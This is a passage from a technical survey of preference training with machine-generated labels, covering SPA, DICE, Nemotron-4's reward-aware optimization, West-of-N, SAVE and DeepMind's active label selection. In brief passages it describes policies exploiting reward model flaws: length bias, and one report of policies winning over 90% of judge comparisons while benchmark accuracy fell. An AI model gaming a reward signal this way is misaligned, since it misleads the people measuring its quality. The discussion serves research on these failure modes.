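The same factor appears as a limit in information theory. Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, state that independently flipping labels with probability $\delta$ preserves at most a share $(1-2\delta)^2$ of their information. The true share can be smaller. For example, a clean label that settles a question completely carries one bit, while a 75% accurate label carries only 0.19 bits, below the limit of 0.25.

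Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, reach a matching result for policy training. They adjust the DPO loss for a known flip rate $\varepsilon$ and show that, for policies whose log-probabilities are linear in $d$ features, the error after $n$ labels is at most on the order of

$$\frac{1}{1-2\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}.$$

Keeping this bound constant takes $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ times as many labels, which is 4 times as many at 75% accuracy and 25 times as many at 60%.

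The value of a machine label drops quickly as accuracy approaches 50%. The Word Collector reward model was about 60% accurate on samples from early in D2PO's training. At that accuracy, the 16 machine labels for each new gold label would together be worth at most 0.64 of a gold label. They would be worth more at any point in training where the reward model was more accurate.

### Errors that all the labels share

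A reward model's errors are correlated. Suppose the longer response is better in 75% of pairs, and the reward model always picks the longer one. Its labels are 75% accurate, but a policy trained on them learns only to write longer responses, however many labels there are.

A standard formula from survey statistics shows how fast shared errors reduce the value of extra labels. If the errors in any two labels have a correlation of $c$, then $n$ labels are worth

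$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)c}$$

independent labels of the same accuracy. With a correlation of just 0.01, 64,000 labels count as about 100, and no number of labels counts as more than 100. The formula is too pessimistic for most real cases because it assumes that one shared mistake affects every pair equally. A bias toward length would spoil what the policy learns about length but might leave other lessons intact.

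The data processing inequality also limits the machine labels for Word Collector to the information in the 5,600 gold labels behind them, so they can't reach the figure of 16,000 however accurate the reward model seems. The machine labels can still help the policy use that information better, as in the experiments on summaries.

Independent errors are much easier to correct. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped UltraFeedback labels and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on them for two passes. As the share of flipped labels rose, ordinary DPO's win rate against a policy trained on clean labels fell from 50.0% to 34.5%, while PLC-DPO, a loss designed for noisy labels, stayed at about 54%. With only one pass, however, PLC-DPO's win rate fell from 48.5% to 32.6%. Losses like this work by detecting labels that disagree with the rest of the data, so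 they can't detect a reward model's biased labels, which agree with each other.

### Does the labeler have to be a separate reward model?

A DPO-trained policy can also rank responses using its implicit reward, so Singhal and colleagues tried two other labelers in D2PO. One was a second DPO model that trained only on the gold labels and did not generate the responses. The other was the policy itself, which trained on both gold and machine labels.

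The separate DPO model did about as well as the reward model overall, but self-labeling was much less reliable. The self-labeling policy failed to converge on Unique Nouns and Math and did badly on Word Collector, though it beat both of the other labelers on Contrastive Distillation. That task's true reward is a difference between two log-probabilities, like DPO's implicit reward, so it may suit this kind of labeler unusually well. Singhal and colleagues think that self-labeling usually fails because the policy trains on its own wrong labels and then produces worse ones. In these tests, keeping machine labels out of the labeler's training apparently mattered more than the type of labeler.

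The reward model's one possible advantage was that it seemed to adapt faster. The researchers trained both kinds of labeler on a few new gold labels from early in a D2PO run and tested them on 250 other pairs. Five labels raised the reward model's accuracy from 43% to 57% on Contrastive Distillation and from 48% to 56.5% on Unique Nouns. The DPO model stayed at 44% and 54%, respectively, even after 50 labels. These accuracies are all low, and with 250 test pairs each has a standard error of about three points, so the result is only suggestive.

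Other studies found a wider gap between the two kinds of labeler. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) trained the two labelers on Reddit summaries and tested them on news summaries. In another experiment, it trained them on UltraFeedback and tested them on responses from newer models. The implicit reward was less accurate in both experiments. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) also found that a separate preference model classified newly generated responses more accurately than DPO's implicit reward did.

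### SPA: 2,000 gold labels and 58,000 machine labels

Several later methods use the implicit reward anyway, since DPO provides it without a separate reward model. *Spread Preference Annotation* (SPA; Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2024) starts with 2,000 gold labels, 3.3% of UltraFeedback, which came from GPT-4. It trains a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on them with DPO, then runs three rounds on 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000 new prompts. In each round, the latest policy writes two responses to every prompt, SPA uses that policy's implicit reward to choose the winner, and the policy trains on the new pairs with DPO. The three rounds produce 29 machine labels for every gold label.

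For labeling, SPA always measures the implicit reward against the original supervised model, even though each round of DPO uses the previous policy as its reference. The score therefore reflects everything the policy has learned since supervised training. In a single-round test, this choice raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 10.6% to 15.1%. Measuring against the previous policy gave 13.7%, and using the policy's probabilities with no reference gave 12.8%.

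SPA also allows for wrong labels. It trains on the 10% of pairs with the least confident predictions as if each label had a 10% chance of being wrong. This added only about a point to the final win rate, so nearly all of the improvement came from the new pairs.

The researchers varied the number of gold labels, so the number of labels saved can be estimated directly. The scores are length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2, and SPA was stopped after two rounds.

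| Gold labels (approximate) | DPO | SPA |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% |
| 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% |

SPA with 1,000 labels did better than DPO with 6,000, a label saving of at least sixfold at that point. But the improvement was much smaller on other models. With 2,000 gold labels, SPA beat DPO by 2.1 points on Phi-2, 0.9 on Llama 3 8B and 1.1 on Phi-3. Some of the gain on Mistral also seems to come from longer answers. After all three rounds, the raw win rate rose from 7.7% to 21.1%, but the length-adjusted rate rose only from 9.0% to 15.4%. On MT-Bench, a test that scores conversations from 0 to 10, SPA reached 6.94 and DPO 6.81.

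Kim and colleagues also replaced the implicit reward with PairRM, a public reward model, and got a final length-adjusted win rate of 11.9%. They argue that PairRM loses accuracy because it stays fixed while the policy changes, whereas the implicit reward changes along with the policy. The D2PO experiments show a similar decay, but SPA addresses it differently, by updating its labeler without new gold labels. The comparison doesn't include a reward model trained on the same 2,000 labels, so it can't show which kind of labeler makes better use of them.

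### DICE and the limits of self-labeling

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, start with policies already trained on all of UltraFeedback. Their method, DICE, samples 16 responses to each prompt, pairs the responses with the highest and lowest implicit rewards, and trains the policy on these pairs with DPO. It can also mix in some of the original gold pairs, and an equal mix worked best for the Mistral-based Zephyr model.

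The table compares DICE to two alternatives, training further on the gold pairs and prompting the policy to grade its own responses. The scores are again length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Further training | Zephyr, round 1 | Zephyr, round 2 | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.7% | 12.7% | 18.2% | 18.2% |
| DPO on the gold pairs again | 13.4% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 21.0% |
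| Policy prompted to grade itself | 15.4% | 14.1% | 20.3% | 21.8% |
| DICE | 19.0% | 20.7% | 25.1% | 27.6% |

As on Word Collector, repeating the gold labels eventually damaged one of the policies, while new pairs with machine labels kept helping.

DICE also gives an example of a shared error. When Chen and colleagues used the plain implicit reward, the winning responses were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. They then subtracted a small penalty for each character, set to make winning and losing responses about equally long. With machine-labeled pairs alone, one round raised Zephyr's win rate from 12.7% to 18.9% with the penalty but only to 13.3% without it. Nearly all of the gain therefore depended on removing a bias the researchers already knew about, and a bias nobody had noticed would have stayed in the labels.

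Unlike the other studies, this one found the implicit reward to be the better labeler. On 500 pairs of the policy's own responses, it agreed with GPT-4o 69.8% of the time. A separate reward model trained from the same base model on the same data agreed 62.4% of the time, and a public one trained on 555,000 comparisons agreed 65.6%. An implicit reward may be especially good at judging text from its own policy. But the study tested only one reward model trained on the same data, using a standard recipe, and better settings might have closed the gap.

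Chen and colleagues also saw no further improvement after three rounds, and they note that others have had the same problem with self-labeling. You would expect this if the machine labels mainly help the policy use a fixed amount of information. DICE and SPA probably avoid the early failures that self-labeling had in D2PO because they label each large batch with a frozen copy of the policy and stop after two or three rounds.

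### Labeling single responses

In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) label existing responses instead of new samples. They take ordinary supervised training data, which has one response per prompt, and score each response by its average log-probability per token under the policy. They then estimate the threshold that best separates the scores of winners and losers in the gold-labeled pairs, and label responses above it as winners and those below it as losers. Training begins with the gold pairs and gradually gives more weight to the machine-labeled responses.

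They report that a Mistral model trained this way on 1% of UltraFeedback, about 600 labels, consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10%. That would reduce the number of labels needed by a factor of at least 10. At the $10 to $30 they cite for an expert comparison, labeling would cost $6,000 to $18,000 instead of $60,000 to $180,000.

Part of that saving may come from the extra data, however. Supervised training sets consist of responses that someone has already chosen as worth imitating, so they contain information about quality that the policy's own samples lack. The threshold is also harder to justify than a comparison between two responses to one prompt, because it applies to all prompts, and a dull answer to a predictable question can have a higher average log-probability than an excellent answer to an unusual one. The theoretical guarantee applies only when every winner in the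 gold data scores above the threshold and every loser below it, a condition that real preference data rarely comes close to meeting.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the implicit reward more cautiously, to choose which pairs to train on rather than to decide which response is better. An error in the implicit reward then wastes a gold label but doesn't reverse it.

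## Nemotron-4 340B: a large synthetic preference set from about 20,000 human annotations

SPA and DICE used machine labels to train fairly small policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes a similar approach at a much larger scale, in which a 340-billion-parameter chat model was trained on hundreds of thousands of synthetic preference pairs. A reward model trained on human ratings for about 10,000 prompts labeled the preferred response in most of these pairs.

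### Counting the human and machine data

NVIDIA says it used only about 20,000 human-annotated examples to turn the pretrained model into an assistant. About 10,000 went into supervised fine-tuning. The rest made up HelpSteer2, which NVIDIA used for reward model training and preference training. Over 98% of the data for supervised and preference training was synthetic.

| Training stage | Examples |
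|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on code | about 800,000 |
| General supervised fine-tuning | 200,000 |
| DPO | 160,000 pairs |
| Reward-aware preference optimization, three rounds | 300,000 pairs |

These add up to 1.46 million examples, and 20,000 is 1.4% of that, so the two figures are consistent. They are still consistent if the 160,000 pairs are part of the 300,000. Without the code examples, though, the human share would rise to at least 3%. NVIDIA also used human-annotated questions about documents from an earlier project, but doesn't say whether the 20,000 includes them.

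People rated each HelpSteer2 response separately, whereas in most of the other cases they compared responses. According to *Steerable Pluralism* (2025), the dataset has 10,679 prompts with two responses each, and every response is rated on a five-point scale for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. The rating guide in *HelpSteer2* (2024) defines a helpfulness score of 4 as fully matching the spirit of the request and 0 as missing the point completely.

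That makes about 107,000 attribute ratings, which can provide far more information than 10,679 choices between two responses. The larger preference set has 28 pairs for every HelpSteer2 prompt, but describing this as 28 machine labels per human label would be misleading.

### How the reward model picked winners and losers

NVIDIA built the reward model from its own 340-billion-parameter base model by replacing the output layer with one that predicts the five attribute ratings. The overall reward is a weighted sum of these ratings. NVIDIA found that this method was better than pairwise ranking at distinguishing helpful responses from merely long ones. Since annotators used the same scale for every prompt, the scores should also be easier to compare across prompts than Bradley-Terry scores. NVIDIA relied on this comparability when it dropped synthetic dialogues that scored below a fixed threshold.

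Most of the prompts were synthetic too. Mixtral 8x7B Instruct, an open model from Mistral AI, wrote questions and writing tasks on about 3,000 topics, along with math and coding problems. NVIDIA added real user prompts from public chat logs and the training questions of two math benchmarks. Several intermediate versions of the chat model, chosen at random, then responded to each prompt. For harder comparisons, the best version so far wrote all the responses.

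If a math question had a known answer, or a program could check whether a response followed the instructions, NVIDIA labeled a correct response as preferred over an incorrect one. For other prompts, it at first had a large language model compare the two responses twice, with their order swapped, and kept the pair only if the model chose the same response both times.

In later versions of the dataset, the reward model scored the responses instead. NVIDIA switched because of results on RewardBench, which measures how often a judge picks the response known to be better in a pair. On its hardest chat comparisons, the reward model was right 87% of the time and the language model judge 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

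### Training on the score gap

NVIDIA first ran DPO on 160,000 pairs. Training made the winning responses less likely along with the losing ones, even when the winners were good. Gains on one benchmark also often came with losses on another. Fisch and colleagues had identified the same weakness in DPO. To limit these problems, NVIDIA added a supervised loss on the winners and used the reward model to keep only pairs with a high-quality winner.

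It then switched to a new loss, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), which also uses the size of the score gap. Let $\Delta r$ be the winner's reward model score minus the loser's, and let $\Delta\hat r$ be the same difference in the policy's implicit rewards. The loss for one pair is

$$\sigma(\Delta r)\log\frac{\sigma(\Delta r)}{\sigma(\Delta\hat r)} + \big(1-\sigma(\Delta r)\big)\log\frac{1-\sigma(\Delta r)}{1-\sigma(\Delta\hat r)}.$$

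This is the KL divergence between two predictions of which response wins, one from the reward model and one from the policy. It is zero when the two gaps are equal. Its derivative with respect to $\Delta\hat r$ is $\sigma(\Delta\hat r) - \sigma(\Delta r)$. The derivative of the DPO loss is $\sigma(\Delta\hat r) - 1$, with 1 in place of $\sigma(\Delta r)$, so DPO treats every label as certain.

If the reward model scores the winner only 0.2 higher than the loser, the winner has a 55% chance of winning. RPO stops widening the policy's gap at 0.2 and narrows it if it is already larger, while DPO would keep widening it. If the winner scores 3 points higher, RPO's target gap is 3, which corresponds to a 95% chance. Fisch and colleagues' distillation loss has the same target but penalizes the squared difference between the policy's gap and the reward model's.

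NVIDIA ran three rounds of RPO, using each round's policy as the starting point and reference policy for the next. The table shows the results on MT-Bench and four other tests. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, HumanEval tests coding, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check.

| Test | Supervised training | DPO | RPO, round 1 | RPO, round 2 | RPO, round 3 |
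|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.99 | 7.90 | 8.21 | 8.31 | 8.22 |
| MMLU | 78.3 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 78.6 | 78.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.9 | 88.5 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 92.3 |
| HumanEval | 66.5 | 67.1 | 70.7 | 68.3 | 73.2 |
| IFEval | 61.4 | 61.7 | 78.2 | 79.9 | 79.9 |

In a human evaluation on 136 prompts, the final model won 28% of comparisons with a late-2023 version of GPT-4, tied 47% and lost 25%.

### Other sources of supervision

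These results don't show how much the reward model contributed. The biggest improvement was on IFEval, where the score rose by 16.5 points in the first round of RPO. But a program could choose the preferred responses for prompts like those in IFEval, and could do the same for math questions by using known answers. The reward model should matter most in open-ended chat, where the MT-Bench score rose by only 0.23 between supervised training and the final model.

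When NVIDIA moved from DPO to RPO, it changed the loss, used nearly twice as many pairs, filtered them less strictly and used a different reference policy. Any of these changes could have caused part of the gain.

The chat model had many other sources of supervision. Mixtral wrote the prompts and the first round of training responses, so some of the human feedback used to train Mixtral may have indirectly influenced the chat model. Language models judged the early preference pairs and checked synthetic code. NVIDIA also added existing datasets on science, finance, function calling and staying on topic. The reward model started from the base model, which had trained on 9 trillion tokens, including some question-and-answer examples near the end.

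No ablation in the report isolates the reward model's contribution. To measure it, NVIDIA could have trained the same policy with DPO on the HelpSteer2 pairs alone, or kept the synthetic pairs fixed and changed only the judge. The case does show that a company can build a competitive chat model with few new human annotations if it already has a strong base model and plenty of other supervision. A small team with 10,000 ratings and a 7-billion-parameter model shouldn't expect the same result.

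NVIDIA has since focused more on AI agents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) tests its models on tasks such as repairing software, working in a terminal and browsing the web. Programs can check many of the results, so a learned reward model matters less.

### How self-training reinforces errors

More accurate reward models produce better machine labels, so several groups have tried to improve the reward model with unlabeled data. In self-training, a model labels new examples, and then it or a new copy trains on those labels. SURF did this for simulated robots, using only labels that the reward model predicted with very high confidence.

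Labeling new data with a reward model can turn a slight bias into a strong one. Suppose length has nothing to do with quality, but the longer response happened to win 60% of 1,000 human comparisons. A reward model trained on them slightly favors longer responses. It then labels 1,000 new pairs that are otherwise equally good and picks the longer response every time. In the combined dataset, the longer response wins 80% of the time, so a new model trained on it will have a stronger bias than the first.

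The developer could record each machine label as a 60% probability instead of a definite winner. The bias would then stay at 60%, but correcting it would require outside information, such as new human labels or a better judge.

### West-of-N: training on the best and worst responses

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) reduces the number of wrong labels by choosing pairs that are easy to judge. It samples 64 responses to each unlabeled prompt and keeps only the best and the worst according to a first reward model. A second reward model then trains on equal amounts of human-labeled and machine-labeled pairs.

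The main experiment on Reddit summaries used about 32,000 human labels, half of a dataset of 64,000 comparisons, and the same number of machine labels on new pairs. The prompts for the new pairs came from the other half of the dataset. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with people on held-out comparisons, and how often the summary it picked from 64 beat an ordinary summary from the same policy. A separate model trained on held-out human comparisons judged the summaries.

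| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy | Win rate of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the human pairs | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Plus two random responses per prompt, labeled | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Plus the best response and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Plus the best and worst responses | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Ordinary self-training on random pairs made the reward model slightly worse, while using the best-and-worst pairs improved it. Pace and colleagues report that using these pairs helped about as much as adding the other half of the human labels, and sometimes more. Their method would therefore need about half as many human labels as a reward model trained only on human labels. This comparison does not measure how many labels the method would save over DPO.

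Part of the gain may come from using a more accurate type of model as the labeler. The first reward model compares two responses and was 72.5% accurate, the same as the second model after West-of-N training. The second model scores one response at a time, as reinforcement learning requires, and was only 70.9% accurate when trained on human labels alone. West-of-N may therefore have mostly transferred the first model's accuracy to a more practical format. The gains were smaller when the first model also scored responses one at a time.

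They prove a limit on labeling errors. Suppose that for every pair, the first reward model's predicted probability is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one. For the pair it is most confident about, the true probability is at most $\varepsilon$ below its prediction. That prediction is at least as high as its prediction for the pair with the clearest true difference, which is at most $\varepsilon$ too low. With unlimited samples, and if some pair has a winner that everyone would agree on, the chosen pair has the right label with probability at least

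$$1 - 2\varepsilon.$$

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, at least 80% of labels are right. But this assumes that no prediction is off by more than $\varepsilon$, which excludes the main danger. If the reward model badly overrates a rare kind of response, taking the highest-scoring of many samples is likely to select it. Pace and colleagues saw no decline with up to 64 samples, but they note that more samples could cause one.

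They also dropped the pairs with the least confident labels and, in a separate test, responses that the policy was very unlikely to write. Both filters helped. When they repeated the whole procedure after reinforcement learning, the reward model got better at choosing among the policy's own responses, but its accuracy gains on human comparisons shrank. Those comparisons include summaries from other models, so accuracy on them may not measure what matters for training the policy.

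### A small budget of expert ratings

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Effective Proxy Reward Model Construction with On-Policy and Active Learning*, start with far fewer preference labels, all from GPT rather than people. They had GPT rate 1,700 responses from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 policy on a scale from 0 to 5, with a written explanation. They trained an evaluator on about 1,500 of these ratings and used the rest to choose its best version. The evaluator then rated the policy's other responses, four for each prompt. They paired the highest-rated response with the lowest-rated, which gave about 15,000 pairs for DPO, or about nine for every GPT rating.

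The evaluator never trains on its own labels, so this method avoids the feedback loop. It also learns from the policy's responses, which are the ones it has to judge.

The gains were small. DPO raised the policy's win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 1.2 points, from 3.2%. With five worked examples in the prompt, it also raised the MMLU score by 1.0 point, from 43.1%, but without them the gain was only 0.1 points. Using the 1,700 ratings directly to choose DPO pairs, without an evaluator, gained less than 0.1 points, so the evaluator seems to have produced most of the improvement.

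More ratings didn't reliably help either. With 4,800 ratings, the evaluator was more accurate on held-out ratings, but the AlpacaEval gain fell to 0.9 points and the MMLU score without examples dropped slightly below its starting value. Chen and colleagues suspect overoptimization, though these differences are small compared with the variation between runs. With 1,700 ratings, choosing a diverse set of responses for GPT to rate raised the five-example MMLU gain from 1.0 to between 1.3 and 1.4 points.

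### Pretraining without labels and checking labels at scale

*GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabeled responses without giving them machine labels. It first trains a language model to write two responses to each prompt, which familiarizes the model with the range of possible answers. It then fine-tunes the model on labeled pairs to predict which response is better. The first stage uses no preference labels, so it can't reinforce wrong ones.

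The second stage also uses label smoothing, which treats each label as 90% certain. If $d$ is the difference between the model's scores for the preferred and rejected responses, the loss is

$$-\log\sigma(d) + 0.1\,d.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss plus a penalty on large differences. The sum is lowest when $\sigma(d) = 0.9$, or $d \approx 2.2$, so training does not push the model to be more confident than that. Christiano and colleagues limited confidence in a similar way.

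On RewardBench, an 8-billion-parameter GRAM model scored 11.0 points higher than an ordinary reward model and 5.1 points higher than a language model trained only to name the winner. But GRAM didn't learn from scarce labels, since its fine-tuning data had 400,000 labeled pairs and its first stage used response pairs from the same dataset with the labels removed. A follow-up, *GRAM-R²* (2025), does use self-training, and its reward model writes a justification for each label.

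*Skywork-Reward-V2* instead focuses heavily on checking labels. Its dataset has 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million passed curation. People first supervised the labeling directly, and language model judges then followed their guidance on a much larger scale. Both the people and the judges' pretraining add information that self-training lacks. The resulting 1.7-billion-parameter reward model scored higher on average than the best previous 70-billion-parameter one, and the 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open models on all seven benchmarks. These scores reflect the whole process, so they don't show how many human labels it saved.

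### SAVE: updating the reward model during reinforcement learning

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to further improve one of these Skywork models, which has 3 billion parameters, without new labels from people or other judges. Their method, SAVE, updates the reward model while it trains a policy. At each of 320 steps, the policy generates 16 responses to each of 32 prompts, so the reward model scores about 164,000 responses in total.

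SAVE adds a second output, called the value, to the reward model. It predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses that score above the value count as good, and those below it count as bad. Training then moves the scores of the two groups further apart, without ranking the responses within each group.

One of the researchers' examples shows why this can be better than pairing the best response with the worst. A prompt asked for the topic of a passage about early color film. Two correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography," scored 7.47 and 7.72. If these were the lowest and highest scores, pairing them would train the reward model to prefer the second wording. Both scores are above the prompt's value of 5.38, so SAVE counts both responses as good.

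SAVE also leaves out responses whose scores are too close to the value. At the start, a response has to score at least 1.1 points above or below it, and this margin shrinks during training. With the settings in the main experiments, the margin reaches zero halfway through training, so the filter no longer applies after that.

The table gives the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks, with either of two policies supplying the responses.

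| Further training | Qwen2.5 3B policy | Qwen3 4B policy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| More training on existing labeled pairs | 76.4% | 76.4% |
| Best-against-worst pairs | 76.0% | 76.1% |
| SAVE with a frozen policy | 76.4% | 76.5% |
| SAVE | 76.7% | 77.3% |

The improvement is real but small. Best-against-worst pairs, which worked well in West-of-N, helped very little here. The reason may be that the Skywork model was already strong, or that it was labeling its own training data instead of learning from a more accurate labeler.

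A Qwen3 policy trained with the improved reward model did somewhat better than one trained with the original. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 54.2%, compared with 51.7%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard v2 was 33.9%, compared with 30.2%. The policy scored 31.9% on Arena-Hard v2 before any reinforcement learning, so training with the original reward model made it worse on that test. Language models judged all these comparisons, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that human evaluation would be stronger evidence.

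SAVE mainly protects against uncertain labels. If the reward model confidently overrates a kind of response, those responses score far above the value, count as good and pass the filter. Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning steers the policy toward responses the reward model misjudges, which gives the reward model useful examples to learn from. But SAVE labels those examples with the same reward model, so it has no independent check for wrong scores.

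## Google DeepMind's test of label savings with 200,000 simulated choices

An algorithm from Google DeepMind updates its reward model at every training step, as SAVE does, but also collects 64 new preference labels each time. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that the algorithm needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match a conventional method trained on 200,000. The researchers project a 1,000-fold saving at a million labels. But the conventional method also used a reward model, so this comparison doesn't show how many labels a reward model saves over DPO.

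### The simulated annotator

The policy is a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma language model, after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training. Asghari and colleagues drew 202,000 prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, summarization, math, science and other subjects. They used 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

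A simulator compared the responses in place of people. It scored both responses to each prompt with a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, which is much larger than the policy. It then used the Bradley-Terry formula to turn the two scores into a probability of choosing each response, and chose at random according to those probabilities. When the scores differed by 1, it picked the lower-scoring response 27% of the time, so its choices were about as noisy as an inconsistent annotator's.

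The same simulator measured the results by comparing the trained policy's response to each held-out prompt with the starting policy's. The win rate is the average probability that the simulator would choose the trained policy's response. A policy that learned to exploit a flaw in the simulator would therefore get a higher win rate.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* reports that when a weak reward model supplied both the labels and the win rates, some policies won over 90% of comparisons while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. The Gemini simulator is a far stronger judge, and Asghari and colleagues expect its more complex choices to resemble human ones more closely. But they report only its win rates and no benchmark scores to check them against.

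### Four ways to collect the choices

The experiment compares four algorithms. Each collects choices in batches of 64, trains a reward model on them, and uses the reward model to train the policy.

Offline RLHF collects all its choices before training, using only responses from the starting policy. Periodic RLHF pauses after every 25,600 choices to retrain both models from their starting points on all choices so far, then uses the new policy to write the next responses. Meta's procedure for Llama 2 was similar. Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. Information-directed exploration also updates both after every batch, but is more selective about which two responses the annotator compares.

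| Algorithm | Policy that writes the responses | Responses compared | Policy training pairs per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline RLHF | Starting policy | Two random samples | 1 |
| Periodic RLHF | Updated every 25,600 choices | Two random samples | 1 |
| Online RLHF | Updated every 64 choices | Two random samples out of 16 | up to 4 |
| Information-directed exploration | Updated every 64 choices | The two out of 16 with the most uncertain outcome | up to 4 |

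For periodic RLHF, the last column counts only the final round of training.

Offline RLHF had an advantage because the label counts leave out the simulator judgments used to choose its checkpoint. It saved a checkpoint every 160 updates and kept the one with the highest win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. A run on 200,000 choices has 3,125 batches, so it produces about 20 checkpoints and requires roughly 20,000 extra judgments. A team with human annotators would have to pay for those judgments or choose a checkpoint another way.

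### Updating the policy without a collapse

The policy update is simpler than PPO. Take a response $y$ and an alternative $y'$ to the same prompt, and let $p$ be the reward model's estimate of the probability that $y$ wins. The algorithm moves the policy's parameters in the direction

$$\big(p - \tfrac12\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

which makes $y$ more likely if the reward model expects it to win and less likely if it doesn't. The algorithm then repeats the update with the two responses swapped. If their rewards differ by 1, $p$ is 0.73, so the better response gets a weight of 0.23 and the worse one gets −0.23. Two responses with equal rewards get weights of zero.

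A penalty keeps the policy close to a moving average of its own recent parameters instead of a fixed reference policy.

Earlier online algorithms of this kind improved for a while and then collapsed. Developers can go back to a checkpoint from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but in these experiments both remedies led to a lower win rate. Asghari and colleagues instead add a small positive constant $\varepsilon$, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every weight:

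$$\big(p - \tfrac12 + \varepsilon\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

If $\varepsilon$ were 0.02, a value chosen here for illustration, the weights in the example would become 0.25 and −0.21. The update would then raise the better response slightly more strongly than it lowers the worse one.

The researchers show that the nudge prevents the collapse but don't explain why. One possible reason is that during training, the policy picks each token from only its five most likely options. Without the nudge, probability taken from a losing response can drift to tokens outside those five, which the policy doesn't sample, so the reward model doesn't score them. The nudge reinforces only sampled tokens, so on average it moves probability back to the top five. The supervised loss that NVIDIA added to DPO served a similar purpose.

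### Labels in one training step

Each step of online RLHF begins with 64 prompts. The policy generates 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator chooses between two of them, which gives 64 choices. The reward model trains on these choices and then scores all the responses.

For each of these prompts, the policy trains on the pair that the annotator compared and the pair with the highest and lowest rewards. These can be the same pair. The policy then writes 16 responses to each of another 64 prompts, for which the algorithm collects no choices, and the reward model selects two pairs per prompt. In total, 64 choices lead to 2,048 scored responses and up to 256 distinct training pairs, half of them on prompts without a choice.

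The annotator's choices affect the policy only through the reward model, whose estimate sets the weight of every pair, including the 64 that the annotator compared. If the annotator prefers one response but the updated reward model still scores the other higher, training moves the policy toward the higher-scoring response.

After 20,000 choices, the policy has trained on up to 80,000 distinct machine-labeled pairs. That is at most four per choice, far fewer than the 29 machine labels per gold label in SPA. Offline RLHF trains on up to 200,000 pairs when it has 200,000 choices, so more machine labels can't explain why the new algorithm does as well with a tenth of the choices. The new algorithm's pairs may be more informative, though, because many of them compare the best of 16 responses with the worst.

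### Picking the pair with the most uncertain outcome

For information-directed exploration, Asghari and colleagues add 100 small networks to the reward model. Each takes the main network's internal representation of a response as input and outputs its own score. Together they increase the parameter count by well under 5%.

Each small network has a trained part and a part with fixed random weights, and its score is the sum of the two. Where the choices give clear evidence, the trained parts learn to correct for the random ones, and the 100 networks give similar scores. On unfamiliar responses, the random parts still make the scores differ. The spread of the scores therefore indicates how much the reward model still has to learn.

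Sixteen responses to a prompt make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, the algorithm computes 100 predictions of which response would win. It then sends the annotator the pair whose predictions have the highest variance. Three hypothetical pairs show how this differs from other rules for choosing pairs.

| Pair | Predicted chance that the first response wins | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% from every network | 0 |
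| B | 10% from half the networks, 90% from the other half | 0.16 |
| C | 99% from every network | 0 |

The variance rule picks pair B. The networks all predict a toss-up for pair A, so another choice on that pair would improve the reward model little. D2PO picks the pairs with the closest scores, and it ranks A and B equally because both average out to a tie. A rule that favors large predicted differences would pick C.

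In one published example, the task is to decide whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of answers with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral." Random selection would often waste a choice on two versions of the same answer, so a much simpler rule that skips near-duplicates might provide some of the benefit.

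Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, warn against choosing pairs by the size of the uncertainty alone. Suppose one pair's reward difference lies between 3 and 6, and another's lies between −0.5 and 0.5. The first pair's range is three times as wide, but its winner is already clear, so a label for the second pair is more useful. DeepMind's rule mostly avoids this problem because it measures the variance of probabilities instead of rewards. If half the networks predicted the low end of each range and half the high end, the variance in probability would be about 30 times as large for the second pair as for the first.

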